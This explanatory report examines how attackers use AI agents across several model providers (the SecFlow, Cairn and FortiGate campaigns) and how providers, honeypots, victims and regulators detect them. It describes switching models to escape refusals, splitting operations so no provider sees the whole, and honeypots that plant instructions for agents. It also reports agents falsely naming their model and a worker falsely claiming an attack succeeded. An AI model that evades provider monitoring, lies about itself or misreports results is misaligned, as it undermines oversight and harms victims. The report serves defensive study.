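How much each provider sees depends on how the scaffold divides the work. If one model handles a whole break-in, its provider can read most of it, but each provider sees much less if every stage goes to a different model. Scaffolds often pass results from one model to the next, though, so a model that writes the final report may receive a summary of all the earlier stages. Its provider may have the most complete view of the break-in, but the attacker has probably stolen the data by then.

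### Why people mix models

Price is one reason operations use several providers. An agent that runs for days uses a lot of tokens, and DeepSeek charges far less for them than Anthropic does. Legitimate companies also give routine work to cheap models.

Models also differ in what they can do. In Bangladesh, one person used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news for livestreams. A program asked Claude for batches of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 descriptions of images. Claude does not generate images, so Anthropic thinks the descriptions probably went to other companies' models. Those companies would have received requests for pictures, perhaps without the false stories the pictures were meant to illustrate. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a similar case, in which an influence operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed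 intended for other companies' video models.

Some people switch models because one refuses a request. Of these reasons for switching, only this one is a response to safeguards, and it is hard to establish from a list of the models somebody used. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a Chinese-speaking attacker who let DeepSeek choose and attack targets through an open-source scaffold called Hermes Agent. The attacker had also set up Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Unit 42 infers that the Western providers' controls made their models less useful for autonomous attacks and probably led the attacker to the most permissive model.

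The evidence for this is stronger for OpenAI than for Anthropic. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had refused requests and that, after repeated attempts, it had disabled an account it believes belonged to the attacker. The Claude Code history had only ten entries, which were model checks, connection tests and one request to install software. None was a request for an attack that Claude could have refused. The attacker was also based in China, where people can use DeepSeek directly but need a workaround to reach Claude, and that alone could explain the choice of DeepSeek.

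### SecFlow

The most detailed public account of an operation with interchangeable models is Hunt.io's *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026). Hunt.io searches the internet for attackers' servers. In July 2026 its researchers found an attack script containing a proxy's address in an open directory (a folder on a server that anyone could browse). They searched their archive for the address, got 120 matches in files from five servers, and reconstructed the campaign from the five directories.

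One of the servers ran SecFlow, the operator's own orchestration program. SecFlow turned a short objective from the operator into tasks for specialized AI workers, which handled reconnaissance, break-ins, data collection and reports. The workers shared a file system, so later ones could use what earlier ones had found. SecFlow had five model profiles, and the operator could switch between them without changing how tasks were written.

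| Model profile | Route | Who could read the requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | The operator's private relay | Anthropic, if the relay passed them on, under whatever accounts the relay used |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, in Alibaba's Qwen Code | The operator's private relay | The company running the model behind the relay, presumably DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, in Claude's agent software | The operator's private relay | The same company; Anthropic would receive no prompts |
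| DeepSeek V4 Pro, "official" | Direct | DeepSeek |
| Qwen | Direct | Alibaba |

Hunt.io confirmed three compromises, all in China. The deepest was in the office system of Beijing's Fengtai district government. The operator ran commands on its servers, stole Windows credentials, copied 822 account records and some health documents, and created a new account with elevated privileges. At an education company, the operator read the configurations of 23 AI agents and used credentials found there to download students' conversations with the company's AI assistants. The operator also gained full control of a database behind a university's campus-card system. Other targets included the archives of Taiwan's Kuomintang party, Indonesia's foreign ministry and industrial machines in Vietnam. The operator also scanned the network of an Afghan telecommunications company.

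Any single provider could probably have told that SecFlow's workers were hacking. Their instructions included a manual that covered the work from reconnaissance to the final report and explained how to plant webshells (scripts that let an intruder send commands to a server). But the manual was called "External Pentest Skill", and it required control tests and evidence for every finding, much as a professional tester's manual would. A provider that saw only the work on Fengtai might reasonably have wondered whether the district had hired someone to test its systems.

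The list of targets is much harder to explain innocently, because it is difficult to imagine a client who could authorize tests of a Beijing district, a Taiwanese party and an Indonesian ministry. If SecFlow sent these jobs to different providers' models, no provider had the whole list. Even a provider that received every job might have had trouble connecting them. One of the operator's other addresses ran Sub2API, a gateway that pools several subscriptions or keys. If the Claude relay worked the same way, Anthropic would have seen the jobs under several accounts.

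A provider that sees only a fragment of an operation can also overestimate its success. One SecFlow worker wrongly reported that an attack had worked, and the claim went into the shared files. More than 27 follow-up tests failed, but SecFlow kept assigning workers to plant webshells based on that claim. A provider that received only one of those later tasks could have concluded that the operator had already gained access.

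### Claude Code with DeepSeek

Hunt.io's *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek to Target Government* (2026) describes an earlier case that may have involved only one provider, although the title names products from two. It describes another open directory, with 2,431 files and notes in Simplified Chinese. The operators had broken into a Thai government system that held employees' national ID numbers, an Afghan government application for citizens' complaints, and the systems of two Taiwanese companies. They had also scanned more than 5,890 government hosts in ten countries.

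Hunt.io calls this a two-model split: Claude Code ran commands and kept the sessions going while DeepSeek-v4-pro did the reasoning. But Claude Code is a scaffold, not a model. If DeepSeek-v4-pro did all the reasoning, DeepSeek received the prompts, the commands and their results, and was well placed to judge the operation, while Anthropic may have received no prompts. The files Hunt.io describes do not show whether the operators also called a Claude model.

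### The FortiGate campaign

Between January 11 and February 18, 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries. Companies use these devices as firewalls and for remote access. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) attributes the success to weak passwords and exposed login pages. The attacker was not very skilled and usually gave up on well-defended networks.

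AWS, Amazon's cloud company, found that the attacker used models from at least two commercial providers. The attacker relied mainly on one for programming, planning and general assistance, and used a second for help moving further into a particular network. In one case, the attacker gave the second model the victim's complete internal layout, including IP addresses, host names, services and working credentials, and asked for a step-by-step plan.

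Both providers had plenty of evidence. The first could have seen the tools and plans for much of the campaign, though perhaps not every victim. The second had a single request that described an intrusion in progress, although a hired security tester might send a similar one. That request would not have shown that the same person had entered hundreds of other devices, which no tester would have permission to do.

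AWS does not name the providers. According to a Cyber and Ramen analysis of FortiGate attacks, reported by Cyber Security News (2026), DeepSeek wrote attack plans from reconnaissance data and Claude carried out vulnerability assessments. If so, the company that had the attack plans was in a different country from the company that saw them carried out.

### A tip that led to a ban

Providers could put the fragments together by telling each other what they find. This has led to a ban in at least one documented case. OpenAI told Anthropic about somebody who had returned to its platform after an earlier ban. Anthropic then investigated suspected coordinated activity in Kenya and found an account producing political posts in batches of 50, written to look like the spontaneous views of ordinary Kenyans. Anthropic banned the account and the organization behind it, and built detection for the same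 pattern.

This shows that a tip can work, but the case was small. The posts reached hardly anyone outside the network of fake accounts and local influencers, and the account was used to generate text rather than to run an agent inside a victim's computer network. A tip about an intrusion would have to arrive much faster, because some of the thefts Anthropic investigated took only a few hours.

Public reports can serve the same purpose, but more slowly. In 2025 Anthropic published an account of an influence operation it had disrupted, and OpenAI recognized the actor as one it had disrupted the year before under the name "A2Z". Both companies had already acted by then, so the link helped them understand the actor's movements but came too late to prevent the second operation. In the Hermes Agent case, OpenAI had disabled the linked account before Unit 42 shared its findings.

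### The Frontier Model Forum and government channels

The main formal channel between AI companies is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit. In March 2025, its members signed an agreement to share safety information, and six companies have taken part: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the companies have exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either harmless or dangerous purposes in biology or hacking.

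The agreement may not cover some ordinary crimes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines "threats" as threats of unauthorized access to frontier models or manipulation of them. Its examples include information about possible attackers and technical indicators, so a company could report somebody who uses stolen keys or jailbreaks. The definition does not clearly include an extortionist who pays for an account and asks only for innocent-looking pieces of code. Another category covers dangerous capabilities such as offensive hacking, but it concerns what models can do more than who uses them. The Forum says the exchange has led to concrete improvements at its members but does not report how many accounts they banned as a result.

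The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies have also begun to share information through the Forum about distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a rival's model. Sharing this information may also help against other misuse, because the pools of fraudulent accounts that collect answers for training sometimes carry other people's requests.

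Government channels are less developed. President Trump's AI Action Plan called for an information sharing and analysis center for AI, like the ones banks, hospitals and water companies already use to exchange warnings. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the center would probably help AI companies share information about threats and brief the government. According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026), the center was still in development in February 2026, and officials wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had.

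In July the White House announced a group that would bring together AI developers and providers of essential services. *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (Insurance Journal, 2026) describes the group as dealing with software flaws that AI systems discover, which is a different problem from finding the people who misuse those systems. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues for an AI "threat fusion center". *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that an NVIDIA-backed alliance announced plans in August for SAFE, an exchange for intelligence on threats involving agents.

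### Finding the same person at another company

A tip is useful only if the company that receives it can match it to something in its own records. Email addresses are among the best identifiers for this. OpenAI linked a group of accounts to a known Chinese-speaking phishing campaign partly because one of the accounts was registered with an address that had reportedly sent phishing messages. Two companies can compare email addresses without exchanging customer lists by hashing the addresses in the same way and looking for matches. This fails if the attacker uses a different address at each company.

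An IP address is weaker evidence because many people can share one. Suppose a tip contains the address of a commercial VPN, and 400 innocent customers of the receiving company used it that week. If the tip also gives the hour of an attack, and 5 percent of those customers were active then, about 20 innocent people still match the tip. The company could investigate that many accounts, but banning them all would harm far too many innocent customers.

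Agents' instructions can contain another kind of identifier. SecFlow's manual required workers to route their traffic through particular proxies. A worker running on Claude and another on Qwen might therefore send the same proxy address to two companies, even if the accounts had nothing else in common. Hunt.io found the five directories by searching for one of these addresses, and a provider could search its retained text in the same way. File names, web domains and unusual phrases in an agent's instructions can also match across providers.

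This kind of search works only on text that a provider has kept and is allowed to search, so it would normally miss work done under zero retention or on a self-hosted model.

### What keeps companies from sharing more

Privacy law is one obstacle to sharing information about attackers between companies. Under the GDPR, an email or IP address usually counts as personal data, so a company needs a legal basis to give it to a competitor. Preventing fraud or protecting a network can be a legal basis, but the company has to show that the disclosure is necessary. That is easier for an address used by one confirmed extortionist than for a VPN address shared by 400 people. Sharing an attacker's prompts raises further problems because they may contain victims' medical records or passwords.

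Competition law also makes companies cautious, because rivals that agree not to serve the same customer can look like a cartel, even if the customer is a criminal. The people who spoke to the Hindustan Times said uncertainty about antitrust rules was limiting what the companies shared about distillation. A tip followed by an independent investigation, as in the Kenyan case, is probably safer than a shared blacklist. It is also fairer to innocent customers, who might otherwise lose access to every leading model because of one company's mistake.

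Companies also have secrets to protect, and a detailed tip can reveal how a classifier works or who a company's customers are. The Frontier Model Forum allows recipients to use shared information only for listed safety and security purposes. It warns that companies will withhold information if they fear lawsuits or penalties, or if telling a competitor about a problem also obliges them to report it to a regulator.

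Even companies willing to share information may define misuse differently. One might ban an account for running SecFlow's manual, while another accepts the same requests as authorized testing until it learns more about the targets. If the first company reports only that the account was "banned for hacking", the second has little information to act on. Inconsistent names also cause confusion. Two security companies, Proofpoint and Volexity, use different labels for the phishing activity that OpenAI matched, and Anthropic assigns its own numbers to the groups it tracks. Investigators therefore need the underlying addresses, files and times.

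The largest gap in information sharing is between companies in different countries. SecFlow had direct connections to DeepSeek and Alibaba, and neither belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier AI companies, but its members would have to trust those companies with information about the members' defenses. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of exploiting its models, and Anthropic has traced fraudulent accounts to operators affiliated with Alibaba.

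In this case, the Chinese companies would have had good reason to cooperate, since a government office in Beijing suffered the worst damage. Hunt.io reported its findings to the national computer emergency response teams of the affected places and delayed publication until September 3. These teams can contact providers in their own countries, so a warning could reach DeepSeek or Alibaba without coming from an American competitor.

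## What others can see: exposed servers, decoys, victims and computing hosts

Hunt.io found SecFlow without help from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Anthropic, because the operator had left folders open on the attack servers. Other outsiders can also come across an agent at work, such as the victim, a researcher who runs a decoy, or the company that rents out the computers. None of them needs a model provider's records, so an attacker's zero-retention contract doesn't affect what they can see. But each sees only some kinds of operation.

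### The Cairn campaign

An attacker's own server can hold a fuller record of an operation than any provider's logs, including the objective, the list of targets and the work of every model. In October 2026 Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, searched the internet for exposed installations of Cairn, an open-source program that divides a problem among AI agents and lets them share results on a common board. Cairn's author says hacking was never its purpose. Reuters' *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies* reports that Fagerland found about two dozen installations in malicious use and could watch the operators' projects as they ran. One operator stole a trove of credit card data, and another tried to get agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange.

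The busiest operator, a Chinese speaker, began on September 25 and sent agents to attack online stores in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. By mid-October the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into more than 100, usually after about 23 hours of work on each. At one large company, they found no weakness in the main public application, so they searched digital records for related systems and found a control panel. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they could run commands on its server. Fagerland had assumed such agents would need at least some supervision.

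NorForge did not name the victims, but Reuters identified several from the operator's Cairn activity. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had dealt with the incident and saw no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information. The home appliance maker SharkNinja said the attack hit a separate site with only product support information. The engine maker Cummins was investigating a report about a supplier's website. Reuters could not establish how much data the agents took, if any. Fagerland thinks the operator wanted lasting access to shops and payment systems for later use.

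Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens, or $50 for each successful break-in. The $50 includes the cost of failed attempts, since the average job cost about $5. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* notes that the total is an estimate, not a bill. It also excludes the cost of servers and the operator's time.

The published counts differ slightly. *Hackers Use AI Agents To Make Over 1,200 Break-In Attempts* reports 1,269 attack projects from three groups of activity, 1,139 of them belonging to the Chinese speaker. Reuters attributes more than 1,200 sites to that operator alone. Some projects may have covered several sites, or the counts may come from different days. If all the reported break-ins were real, the success rate is between 8 and 9 percent with either figure. But SecFlow's workers had reported a success that never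 happened, and The Next Web could not independently confirm every intrusion in the Cairn campaign.

Even with the control panels open, Fagerland could not be sure which model the agents used. The best clue was a component named "claudecode_deepseek-v4.1-flash", according to *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026). Fagerland takes this to mean Anthropic's Claude Code combined with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap model. If so, Anthropic may have received none of the prompts. The name doesn't show which company ran the DeepSeek model, so it is unclear who might hold records of the campaign.

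The panels also exposed credentials, API keys and other secrets, and a scanning tool confirmed that 11 percent of those it found were valid. If one was a key to a commercial model, the model's provider could look up the account. With the attacker who used Hermes Agent, investigators could at least tell which companies to ask, because the attacker's files included configurations. Unit 42 could see from them that requests went directly to DeepSeek and Alibaba's service, while Codex and Claude Code were used through proxies.

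### Who leaves a server open

NorForge's sample includes only attackers who made the mistake of leaving a panel open. PYMNTS's *Hackers Use AI Agents to Do Hacking for Them* (2026) quotes the company's description of its findings as an "unusually detailed view" of how attackers work. The findings are unusually detailed, but they would miss an operator who set a password or used a private program that researchers don't know to look for. The scan for open Ollama servers had the same limitation.

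Large operations are also easier to find. If operators leave one panel in ten open, a researcher who finds every open panel has a 10 percent chance of discovering an operator with one panel and a 77 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁴) of discovering an operator with 14, the number NorForge linked to the Chinese speaker. The real difference is smaller if one person sets up all of their panels the same way, as is probably the case. Still, the typical agent operator may not attack a thousand sites or succeed with 8 percent of them.

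### Decoys that test for agents

A decoy server, or honeypot, imitates a vulnerable computer so its owner can study attackers. It has no legitimate users, so almost anyone who tries to break in is suspect. But ordinary programs try passwords on such servers all day, and an AI agent's login attempts look much like theirs.

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes a decoy server designed to distinguish AI agents from other visitors. Reworr and Volkov built it at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, by modifying software that imitates a server with remote login. They placed messages to language models in the login banner, the output of common commands and some files. One message is a request to run a made-up command that includes the name of the first US president. An ordinary attack program can't interpret the request, so a visitor who complies is probably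 a language model or a curious person.

The decoy then uses reply speed to tell a model from a person. The researchers' own GPT-4o test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. A visitor who obeys the message counts as a potential agent, and one who also replies quickly counts as confirmed. One early visitor obeyed but often took more than ten seconds between commands, so the researchers thought it was probably a person.

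Reworr and Volkov put the decoy on ten internet addresses in various countries and gave it domain names that suggested sensitive government systems. In about three months it recorded 8,130,731 interactions and eight potential agents. The dashboard of Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* showed 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones by December 2025, its most recent month. These are counts of attempts rather than attackers. The 14 potential agents came from only seven internet addresses, three of which accounted for ten of them.

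After the first three months, *Hunting for AI hackers* concluded that agents were in the very early stages of adoption for mass hacking. That was reasonable at the time, but the later totals are poor evidence that it remained true. Potential agents accounted for about 1.0 in every million interactions in the first three months and about 0.7 in every million after that. The counts are too small for the drop to mean much, and the test may have become less sensitive. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) found that planted instructions are generally unreliable against leading models such as Claude Opus 5, and also alert the agent to the trap. If ten times as many agents visited but each was a tenth as likely to obey the planted instructions, the count would stay about the same.

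The speed test may also miss newer agents, since a model that reasons at length before each command could take longer than 1.7 seconds. Comparing agents with all recorded interactions understates their importance, because a password-guessing program can make thousands of attempts in an hour, while a Cairn agent might spend a day on one shop.

The location of a decoy also affects whom it catches. Palisade's decoy attracts people who attack any server they can find, but an operator who targets online stores has no reason to visit it. Symantec's decoy captured an agent's complete instructions because it posed as a free AI model, which the agent's operators were looking for. Neither decoy would catch someone who uses agents for romance fraud.

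### Getting an agent to identify itself

Pasquini and colleagues tried another kind of decoy, which requires an agent to provide information to get something it is looking for. To get login keys from one of their servers, an agent must name the model it runs on and then write several short documents, such as a risk assessment.

Agents gave at least one false name in 32 percent of the simulated attacks, although nobody had told them to lie. An agent running on Grok 4.6 used 69 different names in 123 attempts to connect. Thirteen of the 15 models in the experiment claimed at some point to be a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic no longer offers. A defender who believed these claims would blame Anthropic's model for many attacks that other models carried out.

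The researchers therefore ignore a list of names that agents often borrow, and accept the first plausible name that remains. If no plausible name remains, their software compares how often short sequences of letters appear in the agent's writing and in samples from known models. Together, these methods identified the right model in 90 to 92 percent of attacks on the server and a similar decoy, compared with about 7 percent for a random guess. Comparing writing alone identified the model in 36 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the decoy and on how much the test attacks differed from the samples.

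When the researchers told agents to give a fake name, the agents did so in 92 percent of runs, and the combined method failed because it accepts any plausible name. The agents' writing alone was still enough to identify 77 percent of them. That test was easier because it used only six models and the software had samples of every model, scaffold and task in it. Pasquini and colleagues also built a decoy that identified the scaffold in 92 percent of attacks, from details such as how long the scaffold waited for a slow command. Random guesses among the four scaffolds would have been right 25 percent of the time.

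All of these attacks were simulations. They show that defenders can often use a well-designed decoy to identify which of a known set of models is attacking it, but they don't show how many agents are attacking real servers.

### What remains in a victim's logs

A real victim usually has less evidence than the owner of a decoy. A shop's web server might record that an address requested the login page at 3:12 a.m. and sent odd text with the request. An agent, a person or a script could have sent it. If it was an agent, the server has no record of the prompt or the model's reply, because those passed between the scaffold and the model, which both ran elsewhere. The address in the log often belongs to a rented machine or a proxy.

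Incident responders, the specialists who investigate break-ins, may also find the files an intruder left, the commands they ran and the accounts they created. Varied, sensible attempts over a full day without a break would suggest an AI agent, but people working in shifts could produce the same pattern.

Commands may still contain traces of the model that wrote them. Pasquini and colleagues describe an earlier system, Trace, that identified the correct model family in 98 percent of decoy sessions from shell commands alone. But it only had to choose among seven models, each from a different family, in a single scenario. A responder faces hundreds of models, many of them modified. In an attack on a website, the intruder also may not run any shell commands until the break-in has succeeded.

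Responders learn much more when they find the attacker's own software. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* quotes an investigation that found a copy of the Claude agent on a host, along with session logs from the attacker's earlier projects.

Security companies have linked other break-ins to agents. Reuters reports that the Israeli company Gambit Security found Russian-speaking extortionists using the coding application Cursor to break into seven organizations. In September Gambit documented a series of agent-driven break-ins at 25 companies, in which the attackers stole at least 600,000 credit card records. Cursor works with several companies' models, so investigators who know that attackers used it may still not know which provider to ask.

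Evidence from victims also overrepresents certain crimes. An extortionist has to tell the victim about the theft to get paid, whereas a spy or an intruder who wants to keep access hopes to go unnoticed. Large companies keep better logs than small businesses and can afford to hire incident responders. People who lose money to a fake dating profile have only the messages, which rarely show whether a model wrote them.

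A victim can still help a provider without knowing which model was involved. If the victim supplies its web address and the time of the attack, each provider can search its retained text for that address. A match could identify the account used.

### Identity checks by computing hosts

The address in a victim's log may also lead to a company that rents out computers. Its customer may have signed up under a false name, so some governments and researchers want such companies to check their customers' identities.

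In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim, Tim Fist, Janet Egan and colleagues propose that cloud companies keep records for regulators, verify some of what customers do, and cut off those who break the rules. They argue that companies could do this without reading customers' data. Cloud companies can estimate whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much computing power the work has used, mostly from information they already have.

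This helps find people who train very large models, but it is less useful against agents. A bank's customer-service agents and an extortionist's hacking agents both look like someone running a model. The amounts of computing are also small. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training runs. At $7 an hour, the $210 that Shankar spent buys 30 hours of one chip. Even at 10¹⁶ operations per second, the chip would perform about 10²¹ operations in that time, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the threshold.

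Identity checks could apply to customers of any size. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers and report foreigners' large training runs. The identity requirement came from a January 2021 order about foreign hackers who rent American servers. The reporting requirement came from Biden's order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The department had not finalized the proposal by the end of 2025.

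Criminals could get around such checks, as resellers already get around Anthropic's, or rent from a host in another country. But if the same false identity appears in several investigations, it can connect them. The checks would not affect anyone who runs a model at home or on a hijacked server.

The privacy objection is harder to answer. Every honest customer would have to give the host identity documents, which thieves could steal, and a journalist or dissident may have good reasons to rent a server anonymously. A government could check only people who rent a lot of computing power, in line with Heim and colleagues' focus on large-scale AI. That would spare most customers, but it would probably also exempt anyone who needs only a few chips for an afternoon.

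### Identifiers for agents

Another proposal is for agents to carry identification when they visit websites or use online services. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) discusses this, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs. A website's operator could learn from the identifier that a visitor is an agent, which system it runs on and whom to contact if something goes wrong. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) goes further and proposes shared systems for tying an agent to a responsible person, reporting incidents and undoing an agent's actions.

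An identifier that an agent types itself is little use, as the Grok agent with 69 names showed. A cryptographic signature is much better, because a website can check that it was made with a particular secret key. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its web requests since July 2025, so a website can tell it apart from a program that only claims to be ChatGPT.

If criminals don't sign their requests, websites could treat unsigned agents with more suspicion, but this works only once most honest agents sign. Suppose attackers never sign. If 95 percent of honest agents don't sign either, a missing signature raises the odds that an agent is malicious by only about 5 percent. If only 5 percent of honest agents don't sign, it multiplies those odds by 20. Websites would also have to distinguish unsigned agents from people browsing without an agent.

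Only the user can add the identifier to a self-hosted agent. Chan and colleagues therefore consider having the companies that supply hardware and online services require identification before granting access. For example, a bank might accept payments only from agents with a verified owner. That could hinder fraud, but it wouldn't stop an agent from attacking the bank's login page.

Identifiers could also let websites track everything a person's agent does, and give the companies that issue them power over whose agents can use the web. An issuer could reduce tracking by giving the agent a different identifier for each website and revealing the owner only after a legal request. Having many competing issuers would limit the power of any one of them, but a criminal could look for the least careful issuer.

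### Duties to report incidents

Laws that require companies to report incidents have advanced further than the other two proposals. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But for misuse, the law covers only harm from "catastrophic risks", which involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the harm from the Cairn campaign was far below those thresholds.

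The EU's AI Act uses a lower threshold. Since August 2025 it has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious damage to property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The requirement can also apply to developers of open-weight models, but they may learn of an incident only from the news.

Reports from victims avoid this problem. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, organizations in important sectors must send the authorities a warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. The final report must give the likely cause, but a victim can write "unpatched web server" without knowing whether an agent was involved.

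Such reports are most useful when combined. If a hundred shops each report one break-in, an authority can see which addresses and methods recur. Companies worry that a report will lead to lawsuits or bad publicity, which is why California exempts incident reports from its public records law. Small shops may also lack the staff to write a report, but a short form with times, addresses and copies of suspicious files would give investigators most of what they need.

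The 72-hour notification is the best time to include those details, since a provider's 30-day logs may be gone before the final report arrives.

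## How much misuse goes unobserved

There seems to be no credible public estimate of how many operations misuse AI agents. AI companies count the operations they catch, and researchers count the ones they come across, such as the two dozen malicious Cairn installations that NorForge found. Estimating the total from either count requires knowing what share of all such operations it includes. AI companies can't work out that share from their own records, because those records don't include operations that never send them a request.

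Some rough inferences are still possible, but they depend heavily on how each company chose the cases it counted.

### Anthropic's 832 accounts

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators found the accounts, and the study includes only those for which the researchers had enough detail to identify the techniques used. The 832 are therefore some of the hacking accounts that Anthropic banned, and there were presumably others that it never found.

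The researchers summarized what each account had done and matched the summaries to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' techniques. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques. In 560 of the accounts (67.3 percent), people used Claude to prepare attacks by writing or improving malware. They used it for lateral movement, moving from one computer to others inside a victim's network, in only 54 accounts (6.5 percent). People misused Claude Code in about 80 percent of the accounts, so most of them had an agent and not just a chatbot.

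Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat posed by the actor, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months to 56.1 percent in the second. The researchers conclude that more people are using AI for hacking and that their activities are becoming more dangerous.

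A rising share doesn't show that the number of attackers grew. The study also often treats an account as an actor, although one person can have many accounts. The person in Bangladesh who produced fake political news had 29.

The figure for lateral movement is ambiguous too. Attackers may seldom use AI once they are inside a network, or some may use Claude to write their malware and another company's model, or one of their own, to run the attack. In the second case, Anthropic would see only the malware, and the account would look as if it belonged to someone who never went beyond preparing an attack.

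### Why the high-risk share may have risen

Attackers may have become more dangerous, but better detection alone could produce the same figures. Suppose that 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk attackers use Claude in each half-year. In the first half, Anthropic detects 100 of the low-risk attackers and 50 of the higher-risk ones, so 33 percent of those it detects are higher-risk. In the second half, it again detects 100 low-risk attackers, but improved classifiers help it detect 128 higher-risk ones, so the higher-risk share rises to 56 percent.

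In this invented example, Anthropic becomes about two and a half times as good at detecting higher-risk attackers in six months. That would be a large improvement but not an absurd one. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

Better evidence could also raise the scores of attackers whose behavior hasn't changed. The risk score adds its components together and draws on Anthropic's classifiers and other intelligence. If a more thorough investigation finds that a piece of malware reached a hospital, the damage component may go up, even though the attacker did nothing different.

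The mix of accounts that qualified for the study may also have changed if Anthropic's investigators collected more detail in the second half. An attacker who works inside a victim's network leaves commands, computer names and results for the researchers to classify, but someone who asks two questions about malware may leave too little. Agents' long sessions leave more to study, so the 80 percent figure for Claude Code may be higher than the share among all malicious users.

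Other figures in the study are consistent with a real change in behavior. Account discovery, in which an intruder looks for valid accounts inside a network, rose by 8.9 percent between the two halves, while the development of malware and other capabilities fell by 12 percent. But these figures come from the same selected accounts, so they could share the same biases.

Evidence from outside Anthropic is more convincing, because improvements in Anthropic's classifiers can't explain it. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that several groups have begun using open-source agent frameworks in live intrusions. In November, the FBI issued an alert about one of these frameworks, ARTEX, which attackers had used since at least August against targets including banks, hospitals and government bodies. These reports make it likely that agents are doing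 more of the work inside victims' networks, but they don't show how much of the rise from 33 to 56 percent was real.

Next year's figures may be even harder to interpret. Anthropic used the study to expand its detection of techniques common among high-risk actors, so the high-risk share could rise again even if attackers do nothing new.

### What the companies count

Anthropic (2026) also reports a much larger number, the 11.4 million accounts it banned between January and June 2026. That total includes accounts banned for breaking the terms of service or for using Claude from an unsupported country, so a student in Beijing with a fraudulent account is counted the same way as an extortionist.

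The number of bans has also changed too quickly to be a good measure of misuse. Anthropic reported 1.1 million bans in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs, and billing separately* gives a count of 1.45 million for the second half of 2025. The count then rose almost eightfold in the next six months. The earlier reports mentioned only violations of the Usage Policy, but the wording was already broader when Anthropic reported the 1.45 million, so the change in wording doesn't explain the eightfold rise. Resellers who open thousands of accounts might explain much of the rise, but Anthropic doesn't break the total down.

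Some of the banned users had also done nothing wrong. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11 percent of the number appealed, up from about 3 percent in the previous half-year. Most banned users never appeal, so these figures don't give the overall rate of mistakes.

OpenAI counts networks instead of accounts. It disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, or about two a month. A network is closer to an operation than an account is, but the figure depends on which cases OpenAI chose to report. Anthropic's threat reports are also selective, and Anthropic warns that the cases in them "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel.

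OpenAI acknowledges that it sees only part of the misuse. In June 2025 it described itself as "only one part" of the world of AI and welcomed reports from Google and Anthropic that filled in more of the picture. In February 2026 it added that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and not always to one AI model. Users sometimes reveal some of the rest themselves, though probably few do. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes how operators of an influence campaign asked ChatGPT to polish their internal work reports, which revealed some of their security precautions.

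Google has more ways to find misuse of other companies' models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, draws on Google's Gemini models, its research, and the incident responders at Mandiant, a security company Google owns. One of its cases is a working attack on a previously unknown flaw that let intruders bypass two-factor authentication. Google doesn't believe the criminals used Gemini but is highly confident that they used some AI model, because the code contained tutorial-like explanations and an invented severity score. Google could therefore identify misuse that probably didn't involve its own models, but it didn't know which provider, if any, had records of it.

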